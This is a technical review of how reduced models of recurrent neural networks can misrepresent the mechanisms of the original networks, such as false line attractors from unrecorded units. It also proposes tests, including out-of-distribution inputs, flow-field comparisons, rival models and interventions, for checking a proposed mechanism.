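We can calculate the true scores from the weights. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ lasts $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as long as a single unit's activity. In the line attractor network, the two longest time constants are 1,000 and 1.25, so the score is about 9.6. In the chain, every time constant is 1, so the score is zero.

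Much of this error comes from the number of latent variables. The recording lasted 50 unit time constants. A signal takes roughly one time constant to pass through each stage, so a chain of 500 stages can easily hold a memory for that long, but a chain of five holds it for only about five time constants. A single mode can last as long as necessary if its eigenvalue is close enough to 1; an eigenvalue of 0.98 gives a time constant of 50. A model with five variables that each keep the original unit time constant therefore needs an eigenvalue close to 1 to produce a long memory.

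Unrecorded units cause the same error by another route, which Qian and colleagues analysed in linear networks driven only by noise. Take one recorded unit $a$ that receives a signal $h$ from units nobody recorded:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a + h(t) + \text{noise}.$$

If the variance of $a$ stays constant over time, the signal and the noise must together replace what the decay removes. A model that contains only $a$ has to explain $h$ as feedback from $a$ to itself. The best-fitting strength of this feedback is

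$$\hat{A} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that $a$ would have from its own noise alone. If the hidden units cause most of the variation in $a$, the fraction is small and the fitted feedback is close to 1, the value for a line attractor. For the last unit of a plain 500-unit chain, the variance is about 25 times $\sigma^2$. The fitted feedback is then 0.96, and the unit appears to have a time constant of 25 when its real one is 1.

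Recording more units does not remove the problem if the chain is much longer than the recorded part. Qian and colleagues showed that the fitted model then approaches a short chain whose first unit never decays. The fitted model has one eigenvalue close to 1 and the rest close to zero.

Fitting a model to recordings from a low-rank network can lead to the same error. In Qian and colleagues' examples, the $m$ and $n$ vectors did not overlap, so all the eigenvalues were again zero. The weights turned noise along the $n$ vectors into larger activity along the $m$ vectors. With 5% of the units recorded, the model fitted to a rank-two network had a false line attractor, and the one fitted to a rank-three network had a false plane of nearly stable states. Both models reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

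In a linear model, an eigenvalue above 1 makes activity grow without limit, so a fit to steady activity rules out such an eigenvalue. In a tanh network, activity saturates instead, which allows larger errors. Models fitted to low-rank tanh networks sometimes had eigenvalues above 1, along with stable states or self-sustaining oscillations that the original networks lacked. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods, and all produced the wrong attractors.

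Missing units can make a chain look like a line attractor, but not the reverse if the line attractor's weights are symmetric. When the original weights are symmetric, the fitted model's slowest mode can't be slower than the original's, and a sufficiently precise line attractor still shows up as one. Under these conditions, failing to find a line attractor is therefore more informative than finding one.

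### Which errors remain when every unit is visible

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, which removes the errors due to unrecorded units. Qian and colleagues proved that fitting a linear model of the same size to a long enough recording of the original network recovers its weights exactly. The proof assumes that noise pushes the activity in every direction, which may not happen during the trials of a task.

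Recording every unit also works better than adding unrecorded units to the model. In one test, Qian and colleagues recorded 10% of a network's units and gave the fitted model 200 extra units to represent the rest, but the model still overestimated the eigenvalues.

Having too few dimensions can bias a reduced model even when the recording is complete, because the model is small on purpose. Researchers commonly choose the fewest latent variables that explain some fixed share of the variance. For the two 500-unit integrators, this rule would select at most two variables, too few to form a long chain, so the researcher would again find a line attractor in both networks. A rank-one LINT copy of a long chain should have the same problem.

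Variance is a poor guide here because the activity that drives the output can be very small. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a linear network that receives one pulse and has to reproduce its size after a fixed delay. The paper looks for the weights that do this with the smallest combined penalty on weight size and total activity.

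When the penalty fell mainly on large weights, the best network had rank one. For delays of at least one time constant, it stored the pulse in a mode that hardly decays, much like a line attractor. When the penalty fell mainly on activity, the best networks resembled long chains with some feedback between stages. They kept the signal tiny during the delay and amplified it just before the output was due.

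As the penalty on activity increased, the rank of the weights rose, but the effective dimension of the activity hardly changed because the last stages were so much more active than the early ones that they accounted for nearly all the variance. Yet small perturbations along low-variance directions could have the largest effects on the output. A reduced model chosen to maximize explained variance would therefore leave out much of the mechanism, even if the researcher had recorded every unit without error.

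Whether the additional directions stay hidden in the activity depends on what else the network is optimized to do. When the optimization also penalized sensitivity to noise, the signal could no longer shrink to almost nothing during the delay. The additional directions then carried enough of the activity that its effective dimension rose with the rank.

### How often training finds different solutions

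Researchers built or optimized these chains deliberately, so how much they matter in practice depends on what ordinary training produces. For *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024, revised November 2025), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering several bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves and tracking a position. Under each set of conditions, they trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped them all at a similar level of error.

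They then measured how much the networks within each group varied. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicted each network's next state and compared the rules after rotating them into the best alignment. For weights, they compared the matrices after matching the units as closely as possible. For behaviour, they doubled the trial length, or the delay in the comparison task, and measured how much the networks' errors differed.

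| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | Lower | Lower | Lower |

In feature learning, training reshapes the network's internal activity instead of relying on the random patterns it started with. Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied network size. Without that control, a larger network tends to rely more on its starting weights, which can increase the variety in dynamics.

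Harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. In the comparison task, the networks normally had to report only which pulse was larger. When Huang and colleagues also required them to report the size of the difference, the networks developed additional line attractors and their dynamics became more alike. But similar dynamics did not guarantee similar behaviour on longer trials. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike but also made the errors on these trials more varied, possibly because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely.

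These results do not show how often training finds a different mechanism, because two networks can differ on the dynamics measure and still both store their bits in stable states. Huang and colleagues describe one characteristic kind of solution for each task, such as fixed points for remembering bits and a closed loop for producing a sine wave, and leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work. The effect of the low-rank penalty is also a reason for caution when comparing reduced models. If restricting the rank makes networks more alike, low-rank copies of several originals may agree with one another more than the originals do.

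Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) counted distinct mechanisms in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*. They trained more than 35,000 networks on delayed-response tasks. In the simplest version, a rank-two network must keep its output at zero for a set time and then switch it to one.

Some networks timed their response using slow points. The state moved slowly along a line where the dynamics almost stopped, reached the region that produces a response and settled at a stable fixed point. Other networks used a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state travels round indefinitely, timed so that the state reached the response region at the right moment. During the trial, both kinds of network gave equivalent results and their units fired in similar sequences. After the trial, the networks with slow points stayed in one state, while those with a limit cycle went round again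 and repeated the response.

Both mechanisms fit into a rank-two network, so choosing a reduced model by its rank would not necessarily distinguish them. A network's mechanism can also change during training. In one training run, Kurtkaya and colleagues saw a line of slow points appear, bend and turn into a limit cycle.

Long delays and high learning rates favoured limit cycles over slow points. To explain this, Kurtkaya and colleagues calculated the highest learning rate at which simplified models of each mechanism could still learn. This limit falls with roughly the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only the second to third power for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore lowers the limit by a factor of roughly 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles.

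A small change to the task also affected which mechanisms the networks learned. When the networks also had to return their output to zero after responding, limit cycles became much more common in the rank-two networks. In the large experiment, which used two possible cues and networks of unrestricted rank, slow points disappeared. A researcher who added this requirement only to make the trials tidier could therefore reach a different conclusion about how short-term memory works.

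Some features may still recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks with adjustable time constants that learned several internal structures for the same task. In those runs, the group of units that generated the theta rhythm usually remained relatively independent of the others.

### Two explanations of the same recordings

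For brain recordings, nobody can train a thousand copies of the original and count the mechanisms. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, instead fitted competing models to the recordings that Mante and colleagues had made during the context-dependent decision task. Each model had the form

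$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B\,u_t,$$

where $x$ is a set of latent variables, $u$ contains the motion and colour signals, and another matrix converts $x$ into the activity of the recorded neurons. In one model, the recurrent dynamics $A$ changed with the context and the input directions $B$ stayed fixed. In the other, $A$ stayed fixed and $B$ changed. This is close to the choice at issue in the dispute over rank-one copies.

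The two models predicted activity in held-out conditions about equally well. They captured roughly 27% of the variance in one monkey's unsmoothed recordings. A more flexible model did no better, so the modest figure probably reflects noisy neurons more than a failure of linear dynamics. Allowing both $A$ and $B$ to change did not improve the fit, but keeping both fixed made it substantially worse. In these models, at least one of $A$ and $B$ therefore has to change with context, but the recordings don't determine which.

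The model with changing inputs made irrelevant motion signals about 38% weaker and irrelevant colour signals about 22% weaker, and slightly changed the directions in which they entered. It did not have to block them. These adjustments were too subtle to see in the standard activity plots, which looked much the same for both models.

One reason for the tie is that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues had to estimate the inputs as well as the dynamics. A response that falls from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81 could come from a single input pulse of size 1 if the dynamics preserve 90% of the activity at each step. If the dynamics preserve only 50%, successive inputs of 1, 0.4 and 0.36 produce the same response. Their fits show this trade-off, since the model with fixed dynamics sustained its inputs less well and needed stronger, longer-lasting inputs.

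In an artificial network, the researcher knows the inputs and can remove this ambiguity by supplying them. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues did not supply them when they tested their method on a trained network. That network received the same inputs in both contexts, so only the model with changing dynamics had the right structure. Both models again fitted equally well. The wrong model's fit did have warning signs, including a very large number of latent variables and extreme amplification of some inputs, but neither model's fit to the monkey recordings had such signs.

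The models make different predictions about disturbances. In simulations, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues gave the activity a brief push at the start of the trial. Pushes in several directions grew before fading in the model with changing dynamics, but faded without growing in the model with changing inputs. Briefly switching off one of the input signals distinguished the models much less clearly.

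### When training favours one solution

There is good evidence that ordinary training often settles on one mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found the same uniformity on two other tasks as on the context-dependent one, across ten random seeds at each of four strengths of initial weights. Networks that had to remember three bits developed the familiar stable states and saddles, and those that had to remember an angle developed what looked like a ring of fixed points. A linear transformation of one network's activity could predict another's very accurately.

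Unusual trials clearly showed that the oscillating alternatives, which appeared only under the similarity penalty, were different solutions. On the angle task, one alternative was much more accurate than the standard networks when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but much less accurate when the memory period was short. On trials like those in training, the standard networks usually did better. There is little reason to assume that a network trained in the ordinary way on one of these tasks uses one of the alternatives.

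The results of Kurtkaya and colleagues seem to conflict with this, but their networks had to respond at a particular time, while the tasks in the 2025 study mostly required networks to hold a value or a running total. Qian and Pehlevan note that solutions to timing tasks are more varied. Kurtkaya and colleagues also varied the learning rate and found that it affected which mechanism the networks learned. Changing only the random seed may therefore miss alternatives that changing the learning rate would reveal.

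Qian and Pehlevan's 2026 study of delayed recall suggests why training so often favours persistent states. They showed, under some simplifying assumptions, that gradient descent from small initial weights leads a linear network to a rank-one solution. This solution is close to the one with the smallest weights, and a low-rank reduced model can represent it. Similarly, tanh networks that had to remember either +1 or −1 stored the two values in separate stable states when training mainly penalized large weights. Once the penalty on activity was strong enough relative to the penalty on weights, those states disappeared, and the networks used high-rank weights and brief, precisely timed activity.

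The training procedure is therefore part of the evidence. Suppose that 95 of 100 networks trained in the same way use a line attractor, the other five use a chain, and a small model with a line attractor matches all 100 on the usual trials. The match leaves the probability that any given network uses a line attractor at 95%. Inferring that it does is fairly safe, but only because we know what training usually produces. Similarity among the trained networks does not help if the reduced model cannot represent their usual solution, which is the objection to rank-one copies of networks that change their selection vectors.

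## Testing whether the original network uses the mechanism of its reduced model

Even knowing that 95 networks in 100 use a line attractor, a researcher has to test a particular network to find out whether it does. This is far easier with an artificial network than with a brain, because the researcher can run the network on any input, start it from any state and change the activity of any unit.

When a reduced model does the task and matches the original network's activity, three of the four claims an explanation can make have been tested. The remaining claim is that the original depends on the same causal steps, and the table gives a procedure for testing it. Only the intervention tests causal dependence directly, but the other steps take less work and can show that a model is wrong before anyone designs an intervention around it.

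| Step | Claim that a pass supports | What a pass leaves open | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in advance what would count as failure | None by itself, but later passes become better evidence | Whether the limits were strict enough | If the limits have to change afterwards, the result needs a fresh test |
| Compare on inputs outside the fitting set | The behavioural match extends beyond the fitted data | Another mechanism might respond in the same way | The model lacks something that these inputs require, or lacks a flaw that the original has |
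| Compare flow fields and fixed points away from visited states | The model has the original's dynamics as well as its usual paths | Whether the behaviour depends on the features that match | The explanation is wrong in that region, even if the outputs agree |
| Fit a rival of equal size with a different mechanism | The evidence favours the proposed mechanism over that rival | Rivals that nobody has fitted | If the rival does as well, the match favours neither |
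| Raise the rank | The account does not depend on the original limit on rank | Errors that models of every rank share | Either the limit hid something or the extra freedom invented something |
| Carry an intervention over to the original and compare effect sizes | The original depends on the causal step that the intervention changes | The rest of the mechanism | The step is absent, or it accounts for only part of the behaviour |
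| Repeat over training seeds | The account holds for networks trained in this way | Networks trained with other settings | The account applies to some networks only, or the fitting is unreliable |

### Deciding what would count as failure

No reduced model matches the original network perfectly, so a researcher who sees the results before setting criteria can usually find a reason to accept the model. It is better to write down beforehand which inputs the explanation should cover, how slowly the network's state must change at a point for it to count as a slow point, and how large an error is too large.

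How much agreement to require between the original and the reduced model depends on how often an unrelated model would agree with the original. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the original and the reduced model are each right on 95% of trials. If their errors are unrelated, they still agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of trials, so 91% agreement is almost no evidence of a shared mechanism. The trials that the original gets wrong are more informative, because an unrelated model with the same accuracy would repeat only 5% of those errors. In practice, errors cluster on hard trials, so a better baseline is a second network trained on the same task from a different seed. The reduced model should predict the original's errors better than that network does.

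### Inputs outside the fitting set

Agreement between a network and its reduced model on familiar inputs can be misleading. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers access earlier symbols directly instead of keeping a recurrent state. At each position, a process called attention compares a query vector with key vectors from earlier positions and takes in information mainly from the best matches.

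In the main task, a two-layer transformer learned to predict the right closing bracket in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The simplified model projected the keys and queries in the transformer's second layer onto a few directions, chosen by singular value decomposition on 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions, it made the same prediction as the original almost every time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets was familiar. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model matched its predictions much less often.

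The strongest directions seemed to carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns. The simplification had discarded the weaker directions, which carried the finer distinctions.

A second simplification, which used no data, put all the attention on the single best match. It agreed with the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original, which scored about 75%. This mismatch also counts as a failure. The original's errors at these depths seem to come partly from attention leaking to other positions, which doesn't happen in the simplified model.

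Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one part of the attention mechanism reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on unfamiliar programming languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so new inputs are a hard test only if they require something that the familiar inputs did not.

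The models were small, with three training seeds per task, and the percentages may not carry over to recurrent networks. The explanation probably applies to recurrent networks, since weak directions can matter there too.

Longer sequences are the obvious first test for a recurrent network. The adder and the five-unit chain, for example, differ only from the sixth input on. New noise also helps, by pushing the state off its usual paths. Conflicting cues, such as both context cues at once, are useful because the task specifies no correct answer for them, so training gave the two networks no reason to agree. If they agree anyway, shared success at the task is a poor explanation. Extreme inputs are less useful because they can saturate units that normally stay responsive, so a model can fail on them and still be right about ordinary trials.

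### Flow fields and fixed points

A low-rank copy with one unit for each of the original's units makes it possible to compare flow fields directly. Put both networks in the same state $x$ with the same input $u$. The decay terms cancel, and the difference in velocity is

$$F(x,u) - \hat F(x,u) = (J - \hat J)\,\phi(x) + (B - \hat B)\,u,$$

where the hats mark the copy. For a line attractor, the part of this difference along the line's slow mode matters most, because errors there accumulate.

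The states to compare are those that small pushes can reach from the usual paths, and those between the stable states.

There is good evidence that matching activity cannot replace this comparison. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) released simulated recordings from systems with known dynamics, along with measures for checking fitted models against them. The expanded version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), fitted models to simulated recordings from a network that stores three bits. The models had to infer the input pulses as well as the dynamics.

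Models could reproduce the network's internal activity almost exactly whether they inferred the pulses well or badly. Only those with accurate pulses had the expected fixed points, and one of the others had no fixed point at any of the eight memories. The models with inaccurate pulses inferred inputs that looked like the stored bits themselves, so continuous input held the state in place and the recurrent dynamics contributed little.

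Giving the model the true inputs prevents this error but can make the test too easy. In another of their tasks, a network controlled a simulated arm and received constantly changing muscle and visual signals. Even a linear model appeared to capture the network's activity, because those signals already contained much of the activity's structure. Comparing the networks during periods without input avoids this problem.

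The opposite error is to attribute the effect of an input to the recurrent weights. *JEDI* fits recordings with a second network that generates separate recurrent weights for each trial. In one test, the researchers drove a network with sine waves of 1 to 10 Hz. The eigenvalues of the fitted weights shifted with the frequency only when the researchers limited the rank. They present this as recovering the dynamics, but only the input changed with the frequency, and the fitted model's equation has no input term, so its recurrent weights had to generate the oscillation. The eigenvalues therefore describe the rhythm of the activity without showing how the original network produced it.

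A second test in *JEDI* used a network that stores an angle and outputs it later, and whose fixed points were already known. The fit to its activity had an $R^2$ of 0.94, and the recovered fixed points had the right overall arrangement, a central point and an approximate ring of points for the different targets. The recovered fixed points are much better evidence than the fit alone, because the method did not optimize for them.

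However, the comparison covered only shape, and the two sets of points were projected separately, so it didn't test whether their exact positions and time constants match. The researchers also plotted fixed points from many trials together. Because each trial has its own weights, the ring could come from many networks with one stable point each, while the original has the whole ring in a single network. Searching for the ring in one set of fitted weights would show whether a single fitted network has it too.

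A stricter comparison would pair each fixed point in the original network with the nearest one in the reduced model, then compare their positions, unstable directions and time constants. Extra fixed points in either network would count as errors. Time constants are hard to estimate when only some units are recorded. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (*Latent computing by biological neural networks*, 2025) found that, in a simple model of a two-state memory, the error in the estimated growth rate is proportional to the memory's timescale and falls with the square root of the number of recorded units. A memory ten times slower therefore needs about 100 times as many recorded units for the same accuracy.

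### Rival mechanisms and higher ranks

A rival model should have the same number of latent variables as the favoured one, since a larger model may fit better regardless of its mechanism. Sometimes this means enlarging both models. A rank-one network whose line attractor keeps its direction cannot change its selection vector, so a fair comparison on the context-dependent task needs two rank-three models. The cue can change only how the evidence enters in one model, and only how strongly the relays pass the evidence on to the total in the other.

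Once both models fit, the researcher can find the trials on which their predictions differ most and run the original network on those. This is more efficient than adding ordinary trials, on which the two models may keep agreeing. Both models need to be trained from the same number of random starts, because a rival model may do worse only because of unlucky training.

Raising the rank tests whether the favoured account was a consequence of the limit on rank. The researcher has to work out the mechanism again at each rank, because a rank-three copy could fit only slightly better than a rank-one copy and still select evidence differently.

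If the account changes with rank, the higher-rank version is not necessarily the right one. Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models to the three-bit memory network, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 latent variables, and gave them the true inputs. The smallest models missed parts of the network's activity. The largest reproduced it well but also had internal activity with no counterpart in the original. Models with 8 to 16 latent variables best matched how fast nearby states in the original network move apart or together.

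They found a more worrying case in a network that remembers a stimulus by shifting the timing of an oscillation. The fitted models' internal activity suggested that the network instead stored the stimulus as a difference in average firing rate. As the models grew, the $R^2$ for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the share of their internal activity that the original could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.92, so choosing the best-fitting model would have selected the one with the most misleading internal activity.

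Invented activity of this kind can persist if it has little effect on the firing rates that the model predicts. One way to check for it is to try to reconstruct the latent variables from those rates; any that cannot be reconstructed are suspect. A LINT copy with every unit observed is less prone to this problem, because each latent variable moves the units along its own vector $m$. It can still have false fixed points in regions without data, so new features that appear at a higher rank should be checked against the original network's flow field.

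### Interventions and the size of their effects

Dinc and colleagues give an example of a prediction that would be good to test by intervention. They trained a rank-two network to store two bits, using four stable states in the plane of its latent variables. From the latent dynamics, they found that adding an input to one channel removes two of those states. Their network was already low-rank, so a harder test is to derive such a prediction from a low-rank copy and try it on the full-rank original.

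A useful prediction includes a number. For example, the hand-built one-bit memory flips only if a steady input exceeds 0.533. Suppose a copy with this threshold otherwise matches a trained network, but the trained network flips at an input of 0.2. The copy predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but the barrier between the trained network's two states is much lower than the copy's, so the copy would poorly predict how the memory fails under noise.

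The size of a shift can also distinguish mechanisms that predict the same direction. In the two-unit network from the context-dependent task, raising the first unit's firing rate by a small amount $\delta$ moves the total by $\delta$ in both contexts. In the five-unit network, it moves the total by $0.9\delta$ in the first context and $0.1\delta$ in the second. Like the silencing experiment, the direction of these shifts alone could not distinguish the two networks, because all the shifts are positive.

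With many interventions, the researcher can plot observed effects against predicted ones and check whether the slope is close to one. Suppose the reduced model predicts that silencing certain units will cut accuracy from 95% to 50%, and the original network's accuracy falls only to 80%. The original lost 15 points rather than the predicted 45, so the proposed step probably matters, but other parts of the network can make up for much of what it did.

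Pushes of the same size in random directions are a necessary control, because any network will perform worse if it is disturbed enough. Small pushes are easier to interpret than large ones, which can move the network into states it never reaches during the task.

### How many seeds

Refitting the reduced model to the same original network from different starting weights shows whether the data determine the mechanism. If half the fits have a line attractor and half do not, the reduced model's match to the original is not evidence for either mechanism. Training new original networks from different seeds shows how widely the account applies, but not whether it is right about the first network.

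A few successes don't rule out a high failure rate. If three out of three networks pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit falls to 26% if ten out of ten pass, and to 5% if 59 out of 59 pass. For a claim about one particular network, more interventions on that network are usually more useful than testing dozens of new original networks.

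### A stricter standard on tiny networks

A reduced model could pass every step in the table and still leave much of the original network unexplained. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, sets a much higher standard. In this approach, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, not from its answers to sample inputs.

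The networks studied most closely find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The researchers understand one with 32 parameters more or less fully. They do not fully understand another with 432 parameters, despite substantial effort. That network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

They do understand some of its parts. Two of its units approximately follow

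$$a_t = \max(0,\; a_{t-1} + b_{t-1}), \qquad b_t = \max(0,\; x_t - a_{t-1} - b_{t-1}).$$

Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 3 and 2 take $(a, b)$ to $(0, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$. The sum $a + b$ is 1, then 3, then 3, which at each step is the largest input so far. With no further input, any state $(a, 0)$ with positive $a$ stays fixed, so these two units have a line of fixed points. A fixed-point search could find this line and describe it correctly but still leave most of the network unexplained.

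The researchers built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy by extending the idea behind these units. It has 22 units, six more than the trained network, so the two cannot correspond unit for unit, and most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in it. The hand-built network shows that its mechanism is sufficient for the task, but it does not adequately explain why the trained network's accuracy is 95.3%.

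The benchmark for such an estimate is ordinary sampling. Running the 432-parameter network on 1,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A good explanation should yield an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. Because anyone could guess 95% for a single network without understanding it, the Alignment Research Center judges a method by its average error over networks trained from different seeds, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

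Running a reduced model on many trials would not meet this standard. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the network or in objects derived from it. The researcher would have to calculate the reduced model's accuracy from its equations and then bound the error that the reduction introduced.

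Not every explanation should have to meet this standard. A line attractor can be a correct and useful account of how a network adds up evidence even if nobody can derive the error rate from it. An explanation could also meet the standard without giving a simple mechanism, since the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows explanations to be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The standard is most useful for showing how much a convincing partial account leaves out.

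Later work has made progress on other kinds of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, May 2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of wide feedforward networks more accurately than sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method relies on the weights being random, so it does not yet work for trained networks. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) examined a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by a certain margin. The researchers achieved that margin for several mathematical structures, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The weaker conjecture, that such estimates can always match sampling, is still open. None of these results covers the trained 432-parameter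 network.
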